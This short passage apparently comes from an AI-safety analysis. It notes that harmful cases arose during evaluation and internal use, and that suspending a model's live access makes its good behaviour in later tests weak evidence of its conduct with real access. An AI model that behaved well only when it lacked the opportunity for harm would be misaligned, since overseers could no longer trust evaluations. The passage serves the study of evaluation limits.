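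These cases arose during evaluation and internal use, so they are not a test of adding actions in stages during training. The suspension of live access prevents similar harm during the company's tests by removing the opportunity for it. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave with live access.
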